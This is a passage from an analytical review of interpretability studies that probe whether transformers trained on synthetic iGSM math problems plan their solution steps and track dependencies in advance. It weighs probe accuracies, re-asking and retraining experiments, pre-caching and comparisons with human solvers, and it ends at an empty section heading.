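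However, re-asking lowers the probe's accuracy. The drop is largest in the problem-first format at trained lengths, where it is 6 points at op 15 on medium problems and 10 points at op 21 on hard ones. In the question-first format, it is 1 to 4 points. On medium problems at op 23, the problem-first probe is slightly more accurate after re-asking, perhaps because op describes the problem as generated and the new question often requires fewer steps.

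One explanation for the drop is that the model relies partly on regularities in the description that point to the original question. The difference between the formats fits this explanation. A problem-first model processes the whole description before the question, so at that stage it can only guess which quantities will be necessary, and it has only a few tokens after the question to correct the guess. A question-first model has the question from the start, so it doesn't need to guess.

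Another explanation is that the regularities cause errors in the probe but not in the model. Ye and colleagues train their probes only on ordinary problems, where any trace of these regularities in the hidden state helps predict whether a quantity is needed. The model's solutions give this explanation some support. At op 20, the problem-first model solves most re-asked problems, and its correct solutions contain only 0.12 unneeded quantities on average, while the probe misclassifies about one quantity per problem. The model must therefore treat most of the misclassified quantities correctly when it writes the solution.

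Alternatively, the probe's readings may be accurate, and the model may start with a wrong assessment and correct it while writing. In that case, the model would not have a complete plan at the start. A probe trained on re-asked problems could help decide between these explanations. If it reached 99% on new re-asked problems, the information must have been available all along, and the original probe failed to extract it. If it stayed near 94%, the model would be the more likely source of the errors.

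### Correct answers with invalid solutions

The retraining study by Puduppully and colleagues is the most detailed examination of what an observer can infer from written iGSM solutions alone. A program checks that each solution uses only names it has already defined, computes each quantity from the inputs the problem prescribes, makes no arithmetic errors and ends with the queried quantity. A solution that passes all four checks is valid. The program scores the final answer separately.

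When a model is trained only on valid, minimal solutions, nearly all of its correct answers come with valid solutions at trained lengths, but a smaller share do on longer problems. At op 15, 0.5% of correct answers come with an invalid solution. The share rises to 7.5% at op 20 and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at op 23.

About half of those 750 solutions have defects that are visible without looking at the problem, and in nearly all of these the text does not follow the required format. None contains an arithmetic error. The other 384 look fine on their own but do not match the problem, nearly always because a step uses the wrong quantity as an input. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value. In one example, the problem adds 7 to the number of an owl's organs, while the model adds 7 to the number of its cells, and both numbers are 0. In another 119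 cases, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

The 31.6% does not contradict the evidence for minimal solutions, because Ye and colleagues count unneeded quantities only in solutions whose every step passes their check. A step with a wrong input may also still be one that the answer requires. The finding does show that correct answers don't guarantee good reasoning. It is also a reason to give less weight to results on problems longer than those in training, where the retrained model often fails to track the dependencies.

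The retrained model is less accurate on long problems than the original, even when it is graded only on final answers. It scores 83.3% at op 20 and 58.0% at op 23, while the original scores 91.8% and 76.8% under a stricter standard that counts only fully valid solutions. The retrained model may therefore behave differently from the original on long problems in other ways too.

Further experiments in the study weaken the case that the written solution reflects the computation that produces the answer. One model was trained on solutions that belonged to other problems. Every solution it wrote was about something other than the problem it was given, yet it answered 82% of problems of trained length correctly. Most of these successes were on short problems, and its accuracy at op 15 was only 20%. Another model was trained on solutions in which the words and symbols in the first 10% of sentences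 were shuffled. It never wrote a valid solution but answered as accurately as the normal model, even at op 23. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a solution can help a model reach the answer without being a valid derivation of it. They do not infer that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

### Changing the training solutions

Ye and colleagues treat minimal solutions as a sign that the model selects which quantities to compute. Puduppully and colleagues object that the training solutions were also minimal. They trained a new model on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem, in a random order that respects the dependencies. At op 15, this model computed an average of 2.5 unneeded quantities per solution, nearly all of the average of 2.7 in each problem. Only 40% of its solutions were minimal, about the same as the share of problems with no unneeded quantities.

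This model is an example of level 0, and it does surprisingly well. At op 15, it answers 86.5% of problems correctly, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on minimal solutions. At op 23, it does better than that model, with 68.7% against 58.0%, and a second training run gave 67.0%. This is possibly because its training solutions were longer, which would make long solutions more familiar. Since a model can solve long problems fairly well without selecting quantities, accuracy alone is not evidence of selection.

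The experiment is a weak objection to planning, though. It shows that the model learned from its examples to omit unneeded quantities, which Ye and colleagues never denied. The model still has to determine which quantities are unneeded in each new problem, and it can't do that just by copying the style of the training solutions.

An experiment with a mixed training set even suggests that models learn this readily. In the training set, 90% of the solutions computed everything and 10% were minimal, yet 74% of the model's solutions at op 15 were minimal. Excluding problems that have nothing to leave out, the share is still about 58%. The researchers always took the most probable next token, which may exaggerate the preference.

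### Changing the question

The re-asking experiment is a more serious challenge. Puduppully and colleagues note that training questions always ask for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. A model that always computed towards that quantity would seem to select what the question requires, and tests on ordinary problems could not distinguish it from a model that used the question.

They describe the endpoint as the one quantity in the graph that nothing else depends on, which is not quite right. In the running example, Riverview Dance depends on the query. In their own example, about animals in different habitats, nothing depends on the number of walruses in each estuary, yet the question does not ask for it. Their description fits problems without unneeded quantities, which are common. In other problems, a model would need more clues, such as the statistical differences discussed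 above, to recognize the endpoint without the question.

The experiment tests the idea directly by comparing original and re-asked questions in ordinary and widened problems. Each row has 1,024 problems, all generated at op 20. The last two columns include only the problems the model answered correctly.

| Problems | Unneeded stated quantities | Correct answers (%) | Solutions with unneeded quantities (%) | Unneeded quantities per solution |
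|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original question | 1 | 84.5 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
| Standard, re-asked | 2–9 | 86.9 | 3.7 | 0.18 |
| Widened, original question | 6 | 67.6 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| Widened, re-asked | 6–15 | 76.3 | 9.6 | 0.77 |

The unneeded quantities that the model writes are mostly ones that the original question would have required. Across all problems in the experiment, these make up 89% to 97% of the unneeded quantities it writes, but only 18% to 28% of those available. The text of the original question is gone, so the model is therefore responding to something that the question left in the description.

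One of the printed solutions shows how this happens. The generator built the problem around the number of bones in each mahi-mahi, and the new question asks for the number of animals in an aviary. The model gets the right answer, but along the way it works out four quantities needed only for the bone count, which it never computes. It then returns to the aviary, so the new question does guide its solution, though not at every step.

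Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimality "fails" on re-asked problems and is a product of how the questions are posed, but their results support a weaker conclusion. After re-asking, 96% of correct solutions to standard problems are still minimal, as are 90% in the widened problems, which have many more quantities to leave out. A model that ignored the question and always computed towards the original endpoint could not reach these rates. The solutions that do include unneeded quantities include many of them, on average about five in the standard problems and eight in the widened ones. In these cases, the model seems to follow part of the wrong chain for a while rather than make isolated errors.

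The experiment thus weakens the case that minimal solutions to ordinary problems show planning, because those problems do not separate the question from the structure built around it. Minimal solutions to re-asked problems are better evidence, and most solutions to those problems are minimal. Puduppully and colleagues trained no probes, so they neither repeated nor contradicted the nece probe results. Their finding does suggest checking whether most of the quantities that the probe wrongly labels as necessary on re-asked problems lie on the original chain. If they do, the same regularities affect both the probe and the solutions.

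Their models also provide a better control for the nece probe than a network with random weights. The model trained to compute every quantity has learned to read the same descriptions and follow the same dependencies, but it does not need to identify the necessary quantities before it starts writing. If a variable-specific probe could read nece from this model as accurately as from the normal one, high accuracy would not be a sign of planning. A much lower accuracy would indicate that training on minimal solutions had taught the normal model to identify the necessary quantities, but it would not show whether the model does so before the probe names one.

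## Does the model know the order of the steps?

A solution can contain exactly the right quantities and still fail if they are in the wrong order, because every formula uses values that must be computed in earlier sentences. The model could get the order right by settling the whole sequence before the first sentence, or by looking for a quantity that is both ready and necessary each time it starts a new sentence. Both methods would produce the same kind of text. Ye and colleagues' probes test for the information that the sentence-by-sentence method needs. The nece probe reads a set of quantities in no particular order, can_next and nece_next read which quantities could come next, and no iGSM probe reads a full sequence.

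### The order in the running example

The solution to the running example has only two valid orders, because Dance Daypack and Film Messenger can swap and every other step has a fixed position. The table gives the correct readings before the first sentence and after the fifth, which computes Film Backpack. A dash marks quantities that the solution has already computed.

| Quantity | can_next at the start | nece_next at the start | can_next after Film Backpack | nece_next after Film Backpack |
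|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance Daypack | true | true | – | – |
| Film Messenger | true | true | – | – |
| Central Film | false | false | – | – |
| Film Daypack | false | false | – | – |
| Film Backpack | false | false | – | – |
| Central Backpack (the query) | false | false | true | true |
| Riverview Film | false | false | true | false |
| Riverview Dance | false | false | false | false |

The two properties differ only after the fifth sentence, on Riverview Film. Computing it at that point would keep the order valid, but the solution would no longer be minimal.

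A model that tracks nece_next correctly does not need to know the full order of the steps in advance. Suppose the solution has not reached the query yet. If the query is not ready to compute, at least one of its inputs has not been computed, and that input is necessary too. If that input is not ready either, the same holds for one of its own inputs. The graph has no cycles, so this chain must end at a necessary quantity that is ready. There is therefore always a correct next step, and a model that keeps taking one will reach the query without computing anything unnecessary.

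In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues go further and claim that the models "mentally compute topo sort". A topological sort is a list of a graph's items in which each item comes after everything it depends on. The written solution is such a list. But a standard algorithm builds the list by repeatedly adding any item whose dependencies are already listed. A model guided by nece_next would carry out this algorithm as it writes the solution, without a finished list in its hidden states.

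Training gives the model little reason to prepare an order in advance. The example solutions follow a randomly chosen valid order, so when several necessary quantities are ready to compute, the problem does not determine which comes next, and the best prediction spreads its probability over all of them. Any deterministic procedure gives the same problem the same order every time, even if it plans only the next sentence. So when a model always writes its most probable token, the order is in a sense fixed from the start, but this does not show that the model prepared it.

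### What the probes read during the solution

Ye and colleagues describe the accuracy as high for known and value, which require only a lookup in the text. The table gives their results for can_next and nece_next on problems longer than those in training.

| Accuracy (%) | Medium, op 20 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 28 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can_next, problem-first | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
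| can_next, question-first | 98.8 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| nece_next, problem-first | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| – only cases where it is true | 96.5 | 93.4 | 95.0 | 90.4 |
| nece_next, question-first | 98.7 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| – only cases where it is true | 90.8 | 86.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 |

Probes predict readiness accurately at every length. Their overall accuracy on nece_next is just as high, but they miss more of the true cases on longer problems. Only about 8% of nece_next labels are true, so a probe that misses 13% of the true cases loses about one point of overall accuracy. At the longest trained lengths, the problem-first probe recognizes 99.3% of the true cases on medium problems and 98.4% on hard ones. On the longest test problems, these figures fall to 93.4% and 90.4%. The question-first probe does worst on medium problems, where it falls from 95.9% at op 15 to 86.7% at op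 23.

The model itself can't be getting the next step wrong this often. A medium problem at op 23 has roughly 20 necessary quantities, and a model that went wrong at 13% of its steps would complete about 6% of such solutions. The question-first model completes 78.2%. Part of the explanation may be that when several necessary quantities are ready, the probe has to identify all of them, while the model needs only one to continue.

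Knowing which quantities the probe misses would help explain why it misses them. If it nearly always recognized the quantity that the model writes next and mainly missed the alternatives, the model would probably have already made its choice. If it missed both equally often, the misses would more likely be due to the probe itself. Ye and colleagues do not separate the misses this way, but they find that the can_next probe is much less accurate on the quantities where wrong solutions make their first mistake.

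Comparing the two formats casts slight doubt on another explanation, that the model makes a complete list of necessary quantities and then crosses them off. On medium problems at op 23, the question-first probe is better than the problem-first probe at reading nece. With a finished list, the model would only need to check readiness to find the next step, and the probes read readiness almost equally well in both formats. Yet the question-first probe is worse at recognizing the true cases of nece_next. The evidence is weak because the question-first probe is better at both on the longest hard problems.

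Re-asking also lowers the accuracy on true cases of nece_next, from 99.7% to 90.7% on medium problem-first data with at most 15 operations. On problems generated at exactly 15 operations, accuracy drops from 99.3% to 97.8%, so the shorter problems must account for most of the larger drop. The possible causes are the same as for nece.

### Looking for a sequence

Research on larger models has come closer to reading an order. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, probed Qwen3, a family of pretrained language models, on logic puzzles, word problems and programming tasks. Each logic puzzle consists of facts and rules, and the researchers turned its proof into a dependency graph. They gave the model the puzzle followed by one statement from the proof, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of that statement, and trained a linear probe to output a single number, the statement's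 depth. The depth of a statement *v* is

depth(*v*) = *L* − (length of the longest path from *v* to the answer)

where *L* is the length of the longest such path in the whole graph. In the running example, Dance Daypack and Film Messenger would have depth 0, Central Film 1, Film Daypack 2, Film Backpack 3 and Central Backpack 4. Sorting by depth always gives a valid order, because an input's longest path to the answer is at least one step longer than that of anything computed from it.

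The probe did well at ranking the statements before the model had generated any text. It did much better than a probe that received the statement without the puzzle, one that received only word counts, and one trained on shuffled labels. So a probe can rank the steps in advance from a pretrained model's hidden states, at least when the researcher supplies each step.

A ranking by depth is still not the order in which the model will write the steps. Steps at the same depth are tied, and a number that only the last step uses has a high depth, though a solution may state it first. The graphs also contain only statements that belong to the proof, so the probe was never applied to an unnecessary one. And since the statement comes after the puzzle, the model may compute the statement's depth only once it appears, as with V-probing.

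Zhong and colleagues also reconstructed whole graphs from probes for depth, distance and direct connection. For Qwen3-14B on the logic puzzles, the reconstructions were at first about equally accurate whether the model went on to answer correctly or not. As the model wrote, the reconstructions improved steadily for puzzles it got right and changed little for those it got wrong, which suggests that some of the structure forms during writing.

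To test whether an iGSM model plans the sequence of its steps, researchers would have to look at cases where the dependencies leave the order open. A probe at the end of the question could be trained on the model's own solutions to predict which of two such quantities the model will write first. Pairs that come up late in a long solution would be a much better test than Dance Daypack and Film Messenger, because any model has to choose its first step by the end of the question. The probe would also need to predict the order better than simple rules, such as always picking the quantity defined first in the description. Success would mean that the model had made choices long before it needed them.

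### Has the model already computed the values?

A model might also compute the results of its steps before writing them. The value probe can't detect this, because it is trained to output the code 23 ("not computed yet") until the written solution has computed the quantity. Even if the model had computed before the first sentence that Central Backpack is 16, the probe's label would still be 23. In the running example, reading every quantity once before each sentence gives 48 labels, and 33 of them are 23.

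Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for values computed in advance in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, first circulated in 2024 as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* "CoT" is chain of thought, the written steps before an answer. The problems are short strings such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", and every value is a single digit. Given three examples in the prompt, nine pretrained models with 3 to 34 billion weights wrote out the steps and the answer. All but the smallest solved at least 98% of the problems at every level of difficulty.

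Problems at the same level share one format, so each position in the text always has the same role. The researchers could therefore train a separate linear probe for every combination of position, layer and variable, using 10,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum from the training examples appeared in the test. The probes add nothing to the text, so unlike V-probing, they can't prompt the model to compute a value on demand. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's best accuracy across positions and layers, first in the problem text and then in the written solution.

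| Problem | Variable | Operations needed | Before the solution (%) | During the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| | A | 2 | 17.9 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6 | 100 |
| | B | 2 | 22.6 | 100 |
| | A | 3 | 18.1 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 47.7 | 100 |
| | A | 2 | 17.2 | 100 |
| | C (not needed) | 1 | 43.7 | 23.7 |

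Before the model starts writing the solution, the probes can partly read values that take one operation, but they can barely read the final answers. In the two-step problem, probes on five of the nine models score exactly 17.8% on A, presumably the accuracy from always predicting the most common digit. The values become readable only during the written steps, typically a few tokens before they appear in the text.

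The last problem in the table includes an equation for C, which the answer does not require. Before the solution, C is about as readable as B, which the answer does require. Most of the positions tested there come before the question, so the model may just be doing easy sums as it reads. During the solution, B's readability rises to 100% and C's falls to 24%. Replacing the three examples with 50 randomly generated ones gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the model had not just learned from those three that the last equation never matters.

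Kudo and colleagues then intervened on the hidden states, using the two-step problems. They ran the model on another problem with different numbers and copied hidden states from that run into the original run, covering one equation and four layers at a time. If the output changed to the other problem's answer, it depended on the copied states. In Qwen2.5-7B, states from the written steps had a strong effect on the final answer, and states from the problem text had little. Similarly, the intermediate result, the "5" in "B = 5", depended on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the original equation in the problem. In some other models, it depended weakly on the original equation.

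These interventions don't test planning. The researchers kept the written steps fixed and let the model generate only the number being tested, so the copied states could not change which steps it wrote. Kudo and colleagues explicitly say they do not address that question.

How much a model computes in advance also depends on how much it will write. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer two-step problems without writing any steps, the accuracy for A before the answer rose from 18% to 41%, and the model answered 78% of the problems correctly. Puduppully and colleagues trained the iGSM architecture to output only the answer and showed that small models can learn to do more than this. But the usual iGSM solutions state every value, so a model trained on them has little need to compute values early.

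None of this conflicts with planning in iGSM, because a model can choose its steps without knowing any values. Whether a quantity is necessary or ready depends only on which quantities appear in which definitions. If Dance Daypack were 3 instead of 17, the answer to the running example would be 13 instead of 16, but the solution would still compute the same six quantities in the same order. If Central Film were 0, the answer would be 0 whatever the value of Film Backpack, but a training solution would still compute Film Backpack.

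Each sentence in a solution also names its quantity before calculating anything, which separates the choice of a step from its arithmetic. Ye and colleagues adopted this format because the model was more accurate with it than when the sentences began with the calculation.

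## Dependencies between all pairs of quantities

The boldest claim of Ye and colleagues is that by the end of the description, before any question, the model has worked out dep(A, B) for all pairs of quantities, including quantities the answer will not need. Most of the properties discussed so far help a model write a minimal solution, but this extra information seems to have no such use. They call working it out a "level-2" skill, one level above writing minimal solutions. In their view, the training data do not require this skill and people do not use it. They suggest that it may be the first evidence of a language model learning a useful skill beyond those it needs to fit its training data.

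### What the dep probe reads

The running example has 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of quantities (A, B). In 25 of them, A depends on B, directly or through other quantities.

| A | Direct inputs of A | Other quantities that A depends on | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance Daypack | – | – | 0 |
| Film Messenger | – | – | 0 |
| Central Film | Dance Daypack, Film Messenger | – | 2 |
| Film Daypack | Film Messenger, Central Film | Dance Daypack | 3 |
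| Film Backpack | Film Daypack, Film Messenger | Dance Daypack, Central Film | 4 |
| Central Backpack (the query) | Central Film, Film Backpack | Dance Daypack, Film Messenger, Film Daypack | 5 |
| Riverview Film | Film Backpack, Dance Daypack | Film Messenger, Central Film, Film Daypack | 5 |
| Riverview Dance | Film Backpack, Film Messenger, Film Daypack, Central Backpack | Dance Daypack, Central Film | 6 |

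The solution never computes the two Riverview quantities, yet their rows contain 11 of the 25 true pairs. The level-2 claim depends on rows like these. The next table gives the probe's accuracy on pairs where the answer does not need A.

| Accuracy of dep when A is unneeded (%) | Medium, op 15 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 21 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-first, true pairs | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
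| Problem-first, false pairs | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| Question-first, true pairs | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| Question-first, false pairs | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

These accuracies range from 97.8% to 99.7% across all difficulty levels, including re-asked problems. Always answering "false" would score 83% over all pairs. The can_next probe is about as accurate on unneeded quantities, at 97.3% to 99.9%, and Ye and colleagues cite this result as further evidence for the same claim.

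Such high accuracy on both kinds of pairs rules out some simple shortcuts. A probe that recognized only direct inputs would miss 11 of the 25 true pairs in the running example. A probe could also rank quantities by how early a solution could compute them and answer "true" whenever A comes later than B. This rule gets 55 of the 56 pairs right in the running example, but 45% of those pairs are true, compared with an average of about 17% across problems. In most problems, the rule would answer "true" for far too many false pairs, a mistake the actual probe rarely makes.

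The phrase "all pairs" needs qualification. A sample of at most ten pairs per problem does not show how often the probe is right about every pair in a problem. A medium problem at op 15 has roughly 16 quantities, or 240 pairs, and at the reported error rates the probe would get about two of them wrong. The sample also covers only quantities in the dependency graph. The generator leaves out derived totals that nothing in the problem uses, such as the number of backpacks in Riverview High, so the probe results do not cover them, even though the description determines them too.

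On re-asked problem-first data, the nece probe is clearly less accurate than the dep probe, which stays close to 99%. Missing dependencies are therefore unlikely to explain the nece errors, which makes those errors more puzzling. If the model had all dependencies ready by the end of the description, it would only have to look up those of the query when the question arrived, and nece should be about as accurate as dep. Either the model doesn't find the necessary quantities this way, or the nece probe fails to read the result.

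### Does training reward the skill?

Ye and colleagues call the skill unnecessary because, as they correctly note, a solver can get every problem right without it and the training solutions contain only necessary quantities. But training rewards whatever improves a model's predictions, and the skill can improve them even if a perfect solver could do without it.

A problem-first model can benefit from computing dependencies early. At the end of the description, the question hasn't appeared yet, so the model can't rule out that the answer will need Riverview Film. Only the few tokens of the question and the word "Define" come between the description and the first name in the solution, and by then the model must have found a quantity that is both ready and necessary. Any dependencies it has already computed make this easier. Without the question, it would help to prepare for every likely one.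 In the running example, preparing for questions about Central Backpack, Riverview Film and Riverview Dance would cover 16 of the 25 true pairs. The model might well compute the other nine along the way, since they are links in the same chains.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this kind of preparation *pre-caching*. A model pre-caches when it computes something at one position that does not help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. Training can produce this because later positions attend to earlier hidden states, so an error at a later position also changes how the model computes those earlier states. Under the rival explanation, *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

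Wu and colleagues tell the two apart using *myopic training*, which stops errors at later positions from influencing how the model computes earlier hidden states. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training doesn't reward it for computing information in advance for later positions. If it performs much worse than a normally trained model, the normal model must benefit from pre-caching.

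They first tried this on an artificial task. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *xₙ* and a random bit *zₙ*, which is 1 with probability *p*. It must output

*yₙ* = *zₙ* [sin(10*xₙ₋₁*) + sin(10*xₙ₋₂*) + … + sin(10*xₙ₋₁₀*)] + (1 − *zₙ*) *xₙ*

The model only has to copy *xₙ* if the bit is 0, but it needs the sines of the ten preceding numbers if the bit is 1. A small two-layer transformer would have difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can compute each sine when the number arrives and add up the stored results later. Linear probes indicate that the normally trained model does this. After the first layer, the hidden state at each position encodes the sine of the number at that position, but not the sines of earlier numbers. The probe can't have computed the sine from *xₙ*, because *xₙ* and sin(10*xₙ*) have almost no linear relationship.

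When *p* = 0.01, the case most like iGSM, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, but the model still learns to compute it. The model's scaled error is 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs 0. So a model can learn to compute results in advance that it usually won't use. The dependencies of Riverview Film could be another example.

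Pre-caching mattered much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 architecture, the same size as the main iGSM model, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of earlier tokens without pre-caching, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion weights. iGSM is probably closer to the sine task than to ordinary text, because its solutions depend on many earlier facts that the model has to combine in several steps.

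Breadcrumbs are possible in iGSM too, for a reason that Ye and colleagues do not discuss. The dependency graph has no cycles, so a quantity's definition never mentions anything that depends on that quantity. A model that tracks dependencies can use this to predict the description itself. In the running example, the third sentence defines Central Film. The first two sentences and the hierarchy already imply that Film Daypack, Film Backpack, Riverview Film and Central Backpack depend on Central Film, so none of these four can appear in its definition. Because the model learns to predict descriptions as well as solutions, training rewards it for ruling these four out. The benefit is probably small and ends with the last sentence of the description, but it applies in both data formats and to every stated quantity, whether or not the answer needs it.

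### When the question comes first

Question-first data provide a stricter test because the question comes before the description, so the model could ignore quantities the answer doesn't need. Ye and colleagues again read dep at the end of the description, and the probe can still read the dependencies of these unneeded quantities. Their phrase "before a question is even asked" applies only to the problem-first results.

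If the model ignored unneeded quantities, the probe should be less accurate on them than on others, but its accuracy is nearly the same. On medium question-first problems at op 23, the probe gets 97.8% of the true pairs right when A is unneeded and 98.1% over all A, most of which are needed. For false pairs, the figures are 99.4% and 99.1%.

One reason may be that the model can't identify which quantities are unneeded until it has read most of the description. The sentences come in random order, and the first one in the running example defines Riverview Film. At that point, Central Backpack might still depend on Riverview Film through a later definition. A model that works out dependencies as it reads therefore has to include quantities that turn out to be unneeded.

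Another reason appears in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026). They study how models come to represent information that does not help to predict the next token. For any given hidden state, they divide the training signal into three parts:

- *Direct learning* comes from the error on the next token, through that hidden state.
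- *Pre-caching* comes from errors on later tokens, through later positions that attend to that hidden state.
- *Circuit sharing* comes from errors that reach the weights without passing through that hidden state. It can still shape the state, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

Circuit sharing offers a simple explanation for the question-first results. A quantity that is necessary in one training problem may be unnecessary in another. If the model learns a general way of tracing dependencies, the same weights will also trace them for unnecessary quantities. Training does not need to reward this extra computation separately, as long as it does not interfere with anything else.

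Rofin and colleagues tested their account on two toy tasks in which a feature becomes useful only in the second half of the text. The model has to find the most frequent token so far in the first task, and the token that most often follows "A" in the second. They trained models without pre-caching, without circuit sharing, or without either. They removed circuit sharing by using separate weights for the two halves of the text. Probes had the most trouble reading the feature in the first half when both mechanisms were absent. Without pre-caching, the models could not learn the second task, because it requires one attention step to prepare information for another. Tracing a chain of dependencies may well require the same preparation.

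Their experiments on Gemma 2, a pretrained language model from Google, suggest that pre-caching is particularly relevant to formal tasks. They removed learned features one at a time and measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have very high or very low ratios. Amplifying the features with high ratios made the model write more code. However, these features were not the best predictors of tokens further ahead. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the ability to predict distant tokens from a hidden state reflects breadcrumbs and not implicit planning.

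Myopic training on iGSM would show how much of the dep results pre-caching explains. If the probe could still predict dep with 99% accuracy from a myopic model, preparation for the solution could not be the explanation. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the normal model learns to trace dependencies because this helps it predict later tokens.

### Do people solve problems differently?

In their conference slides, Ye and colleagues say that models compute dependencies between all pairs of quantities "but Humans don't". They ran no experiments with people. Their paper supports the claim about humans by citing one book, Lance Rips's *The Psychology of Proof* (1994), for the view that people typically reason backward from the question and often overlook what they don't need.

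Jill Larkin and three colleagues found that novices solving physics problems work backward from the unknown to the given information, while experts work forward from the given information (*Science*, 1980, summarized in Hambrick, 1998). Suppose the problem asks how fast a block is moving at the bottom of a slope. A novice looks for an equation that contains the speed, then for the quantities that the equation requires. An expert computes the acceleration from the given information and continues from there. The expert's rule is roughly to compute a quantity once everything it depends on is known, which is similar to the can_next property.

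In a companion article, *Models of Competence in Solving Physics Problems*, Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980) reproduced the behavior of more and less competent solvers with two computer programs. The programs differed mainly in how they selected physical principles and how automatically they applied them, and they accounted well for the order in which people used the principles. The preferred direction also depends on the subject matter. Trafton and Reiser note that novices learning LISP programming tend to reason forward, from the input data to the goal.

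These findings undermine the general claim that people reason backward, but they do not show that people have the level-2 skill. An expert who works forward computes useful values one after another, which does not require knowing, for every pair of quantities, whether one depends on the other. The expert may never consider the quantities that the answer does not need.

Studies of how people read word problems are more relevant, because they concern what readers prepare before they know the question. In a 1985 model by Walter Kintsch and James Greeno, a reader of "Joe has 3 marbles. Tom has 5 marbles" stores two sets. Their roles remain open until the reader learns that the question is how many marbles the boys have altogether, which makes the two sets parts of a third. So the reader prepares the quantities before the question, but not the relation between them. Other researchers think good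 readers prepare more. In *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, Hegarty and colleagues (1995) propose that unsuccessful solvers pick out numbers and keywords, while successful ones build a model of the situation. Such a model could well include relations that the question does not involve.

In *Why Does Placing the Question Before an Arithmetic Word Problem Improve Performance?*, Thevenot, Devidal and colleagues (2007) tested how the question's position affected the performance of 72 fourth-graders. The children read short problems on a screen, one segment at a time, and could not go back. They solved 83% of the problems when the question came first and 64% when it came last. Children with weaker mathematical skills gained 25 percentage points from seeing the question first, and stronger ones gained 14. The researchers conclude that the question helps children build a representation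 of the situation, much as a title helps readers understand a story.

The iGSM models, by contrast, are about equally accurate in both formats, as one would expect if the problem-first model computed dependencies before the question appeared. But the comparison with the children is suggestive at best. Their problems had only two numbers, both of which the answer required, and they had to rely on memory, whereas a transformer can attend to the whole description after the question appears.

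A proper comparison would give people the same task as the probe. After reading the description of the running example, most adults could work out whether Riverview Film depends on Dance Daypack, even though Riverview Film is irrelevant to the original question. By the standard of V-probing, they would then count as having the dependency too. Few people would have worked it out before being asked, but probing has not shown that the model did either. People probably do compute dependencies for far fewer than 240 pairs in advance. The claim that this sets the model apart from them is plausible but untested.

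Ye and colleagues also conclude that, with abundant data, a model can learn the human-like strategy of working backward from the question without seeing examples of it. This does not fit easily with the level-2 claim. If the model already has all the dependencies when it reaches the question, it does not need to trace them backward. Accurate readings of nece and dep show that the network can get the right result, but they do not show in which direction it works.

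### Othello as a precedent

The claim to have found the first skill beyond the training data is open to question, because at least one earlier study may have found such a skill. In 2022, Kenneth Li and other researchers circulated a study of a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The training texts listed only the squares where the players placed their pieces, but probes could read the state of the board from the model's hidden states.

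The two cases differ in how useful the information is. The state of the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking it helps an Othello model predict them. Ye and colleagues could reply that the training data therefore require the skill of tracking the board. The closer parallel is with squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Later researchers found that the model's representation of the board is fragile, especially when different boards allow the same next moves, which raised the question of whether it represents such squares reliably.

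Rofin and colleagues examined these squares in a transformer trained on random games of up to 60 moves. Linear probes read squares that affect the next move more accurately than squares that do not, and the gap widens in deeper layers, but they still read the irrelevant squares better than chance. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training run and measured how much each part of the training signal contributed to each feature. Direct learning had a clear positive effect for relevant squares but no effect distinguishable from zero for irrelevant ones. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had positive effects for irrelevant squares, and circuit sharing appeared to have the larger effect.

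Othello is therefore a precedent for learning information that does not help with the next token, but a weaker one for learning information that is never useful, because a square that is irrelevant now may matter a few moves later. In a question-first iGSM problem, the dependencies of an unneeded quantity never become relevant to the solution. If the model stores them, the result goes further than the Othello studies in this respect.

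In Othello, probes read irrelevant squares less accurately than relevant ones, but in iGSM the dep probe is about equally accurate whether or not the answer needs A. This difference is hard to explain. The iGSM model may treat all definitions alike. Or the text that the dep probe appends may cause the network to compute the dependency at that point, in which case it would hardly matter whether the answer needs A. The Othello probes append no text, so they can't have this effect.

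Whether dep is the first example depends on what "necessary to fit" the training data means. If a skill is necessary only when every accurate model must have it, dep is probably unnecessary, but tracking the irrelevant Othello squares might be too. If a skill also counts as necessary when it improves predictions during training, dep may not qualify as an example, because it is useful both for preparing for the question and for predicting the description.

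### Could the skill be useful for other tasks?

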